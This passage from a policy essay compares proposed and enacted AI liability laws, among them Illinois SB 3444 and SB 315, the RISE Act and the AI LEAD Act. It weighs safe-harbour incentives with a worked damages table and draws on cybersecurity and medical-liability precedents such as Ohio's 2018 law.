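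To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report summarising its test results. It lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless. The bill did not require an official or auditor to judge whether the protocol was adequate. A developer that had published a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

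Two details made the bargain especially generous. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently let its monitoring lapse afterwards and keep the protection. The protection also applied only once the harm reached a threshold. At $10 million a life, a careless developer could owe $990 million if its model killed 99 people, but nothing if it killed 100 in the same way.

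OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

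In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the law also requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. State agencies will enforce the law, and injured people get no right to sue under it.

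### When a professional relies on the AI

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act, 2025) would protect developers in a more ordinary setting. Suppose the patient in the methotrexate case had asked a pharmacist, who looked up the dose with an AI tool and passed on the answer "every day". Under the act, the developer could be immune from the patient's claim, but the pharmacist could still be liable.

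In return, the developer would have to publish:

- a model card describing the model's training data, test results, limits and safeguards
- the model specification, including the system prompt and the instructions given to human raters
- clear guidance for professionals on how the model is known to fail

The specification would reveal a lot about how a company tries to control its model. The developer could omit only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each omission in writing. But the bill sets no maximum error rate. A developer could publish poor test results and still be immune, as long as its conduct wasn't reckless.

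The immunity also covers more than unforeseeable accidents, because the bill's definition of an error includes a false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is close to the definition of negligence. A developer that discovers an important new way its model fails has 30 days to update its documents. If the developer learned on 1 June that its model was giving the wrong methotrexate dose, a patient harmed on 4 June would have no claim against the developer unless its conduct was reckless or worse.

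Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill in June 2025, denies that it gives AI "blanket immunity". Her office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. Holding them responsible makes sense when they can catch the error, as a pharmacist should with methotrexate.

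Immunity for the developer makes less sense when a careful professional had no reason to doubt the answer. The patient would lose against both the professional, who wasn't negligent, and the developer, which would be immune. PolicySoup's *S. 2081* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

### A bill that would make suing easier

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, takes the opposite approach. It would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the bill classifies AI systems as products. OpenAI could then no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service, at least for claims under the new law.

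According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also bar companies from using their terms of service to waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could recover from the deployer instead. The law would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the injury happened earlier.

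PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* explains that a plaintiff could win under the bill by proving that the developer failed to use reasonable care in designing the product. Safeguards would still matter, because the developer could cite its tests and design records in its defense, but it would get no automatic credit for having them. PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "introduced" in August 2026.

### Could Washington override the states?

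The RISE Act would displace state claims against developers that met its conditions, while the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections. Other federal proposals target state AI laws.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. The department then joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) lists the suit among the events that preceded the state's decision to replace the law.

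Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California's SB 53 would be an obvious target. Ordinary negligence law isn't aimed at AI, so the methotrexate patient's claim would probably survive, though a developer might argue that a verdict faulting its training methods amounts to regulating development.

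A Senate draft from September goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care might help injured people if they could enforce it themselves or if state injury law survived. If only the government could enforce it and the override reached injury claims, injured people would lose their existing rights without gaining new ones.

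### What would companies do to earn protection?

Supporters of legal protection make three main arguments. A company that knows the rules can plan for them, which matters most to small deployers that couldn't survive one bad verdict. Shared standards would also mean that each jury doesn't have to invent its own. And protection could keep companies from being penalized for looking for dangers in their own systems.

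In the earlier example, a detector let staff prevent three of the year's ten serious incidents, but the company paid $8 million more in damages because its own alerts helped the remaining victims win. Suppose a new law halves every victim's chance of winning against a company that qualifies for protection:

| | Total harm | Company pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, no protection | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
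| Detector, no protection | $70 million | $28 million | $42 million |
| Detector that earns protection | $70 million | $14 million | $56 million |
| No detector, but a written policy earns protection | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |

If a working detector earns legal protection, the company saves $6 million by installing it. Victims as a group are also better off than with no detector, although each of them is less likely to win a lawsuit.

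In the last row, a written policy is enough to earn protection, so the company's cheapest choice is to write the policy and skip the detector. The harm stays at $100 million, and victims bear more of it than under any other arrangement. A protection law can therefore make people safer or less safe, depending on what a company has to prove.

SB 3444 and the RISE Act are closer to the last row, because both would mainly reward publishing documents. Utah is stricter because it requires a supplier to show that it carried out its policy, including the testing.

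Someone also has to judge whether the detector works. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations do this by certifying AI models. An early version of the bill offered developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Specialist certifiers could update standards faster than a legislature can. But if developers choose and pay their certifier, strict certifiers will lose customers to lenient ones unless the state withdraws approval from certifiers when models they approved keep causing harm.

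Standards can also become outdated. NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, two years before the Mythos 5 incident. Texas partly deals with this by requiring companies to follow the latest version, but that helps only if NIST keeps revising it.

### Does good documentation protect a developer anyway?

A responsible developer may not need a new law to get legal protection for its documented safety measures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al.) argues that thorough documentation already lowers such a developer's legal exposure, because the developer can show which risks it considered and how it dealt with them. The paper draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

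The nuclear and aviation industries show that companies can keep detailed records of complex systems and that outsiders can audit them. They provide much less evidence that the records reduce what companies pay. American nuclear operators have a legal cap on their liability and a shared insurance pool, but neither is a reward for good record-keeping. Aviation has some of the strictest documentation rules of any industry, yet after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, employees' internal messages became some of the most damaging evidence against Boeing.

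Hospitals provide better evidence, though it concerns openness more than documentation. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting its errors to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. However, malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the offers of money may have mattered as much as the honesty.

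So the argument holds for a developer whose records show sensible decisions, but not if they show that managers ignored warnings. That is good for the public, but it won't reassure a company that doesn't yet know what its tests will find.

### Ohio's experiment with cybersecurity

The closest precedent for the AI proposals is an Ohio law from 2018. It gives a business that suffers a data breach an affirmative defence to tort claims alleging that it lacked reasonable security measures. To qualify, the business must have created, maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Unlike the protections in Utah and Texas, Ohio's applies to private lawsuits.

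Ohio's law addresses some of the usual objections. What it requires depends on a business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a small shop doesn't need the same programme as a bank. When a framework changes, businesses have a year to catch up. But no official checks the programme before a breach, and if the business qualifies, victims lose their tort claim however much they suffered.

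After eight years, there is little evidence of what the law has achieved. Few published rulings apply the defence, and there seems to be no good study of whether breaches became less common in Ohio. The defence may be hard to use early in a case. A business has to prove with documents and experts that its programme matched the framework, and many breach cases settle or fail for other reasons before then. A similar AI law might not give companies the certainty they hope for.

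Medicine provides a little more evidence. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined past malpractice claims in Oregon to see what would have happened if doctors who followed clinical guidelines had been legally protected. They concluded that the main benefit might be safer care rather than fewer payouts. If the same is true of AI, a protection law whose conditions make products safer could be worthwhile even if companies seldom win a case with it.

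Those conditions are harder to write for AI than for cybersecurity. A security framework lists concrete measures, such as encrypting data and closing former employees' accounts, and an expert can check whether a business took them. NIST's generative AI profile contains just over 200 suggested actions, many of them about management, but it sets no limit on how often a pharmacy chatbot may give a wrong dose. Two experts could easily disagree about whether the chain had "substantially" complied.

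Other states have disagreed about how much protection to offer. In 2024, Florida's legislature passed broad legal protection for businesses that suffer data breaches, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, objecting that it would encourage businesses to do the minimum. Connecticut's narrower 2021 law protects a business with a conforming security programme from punitive damages, but the business still has to compensate victims.

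Connecticut's version looks like the better model for AI. The methotrexate patient could still recover his losses, and the chain would have less reason to fear that its own test results would lead to punitive damages. Connecticut's approach would also do less harm if the conditions were too easy to meet, because no victim would lose compensation. The conditions should still include a requirement that a written policy can't satisfy, such as a log showing that the dose filter was on when the patient asked his question.
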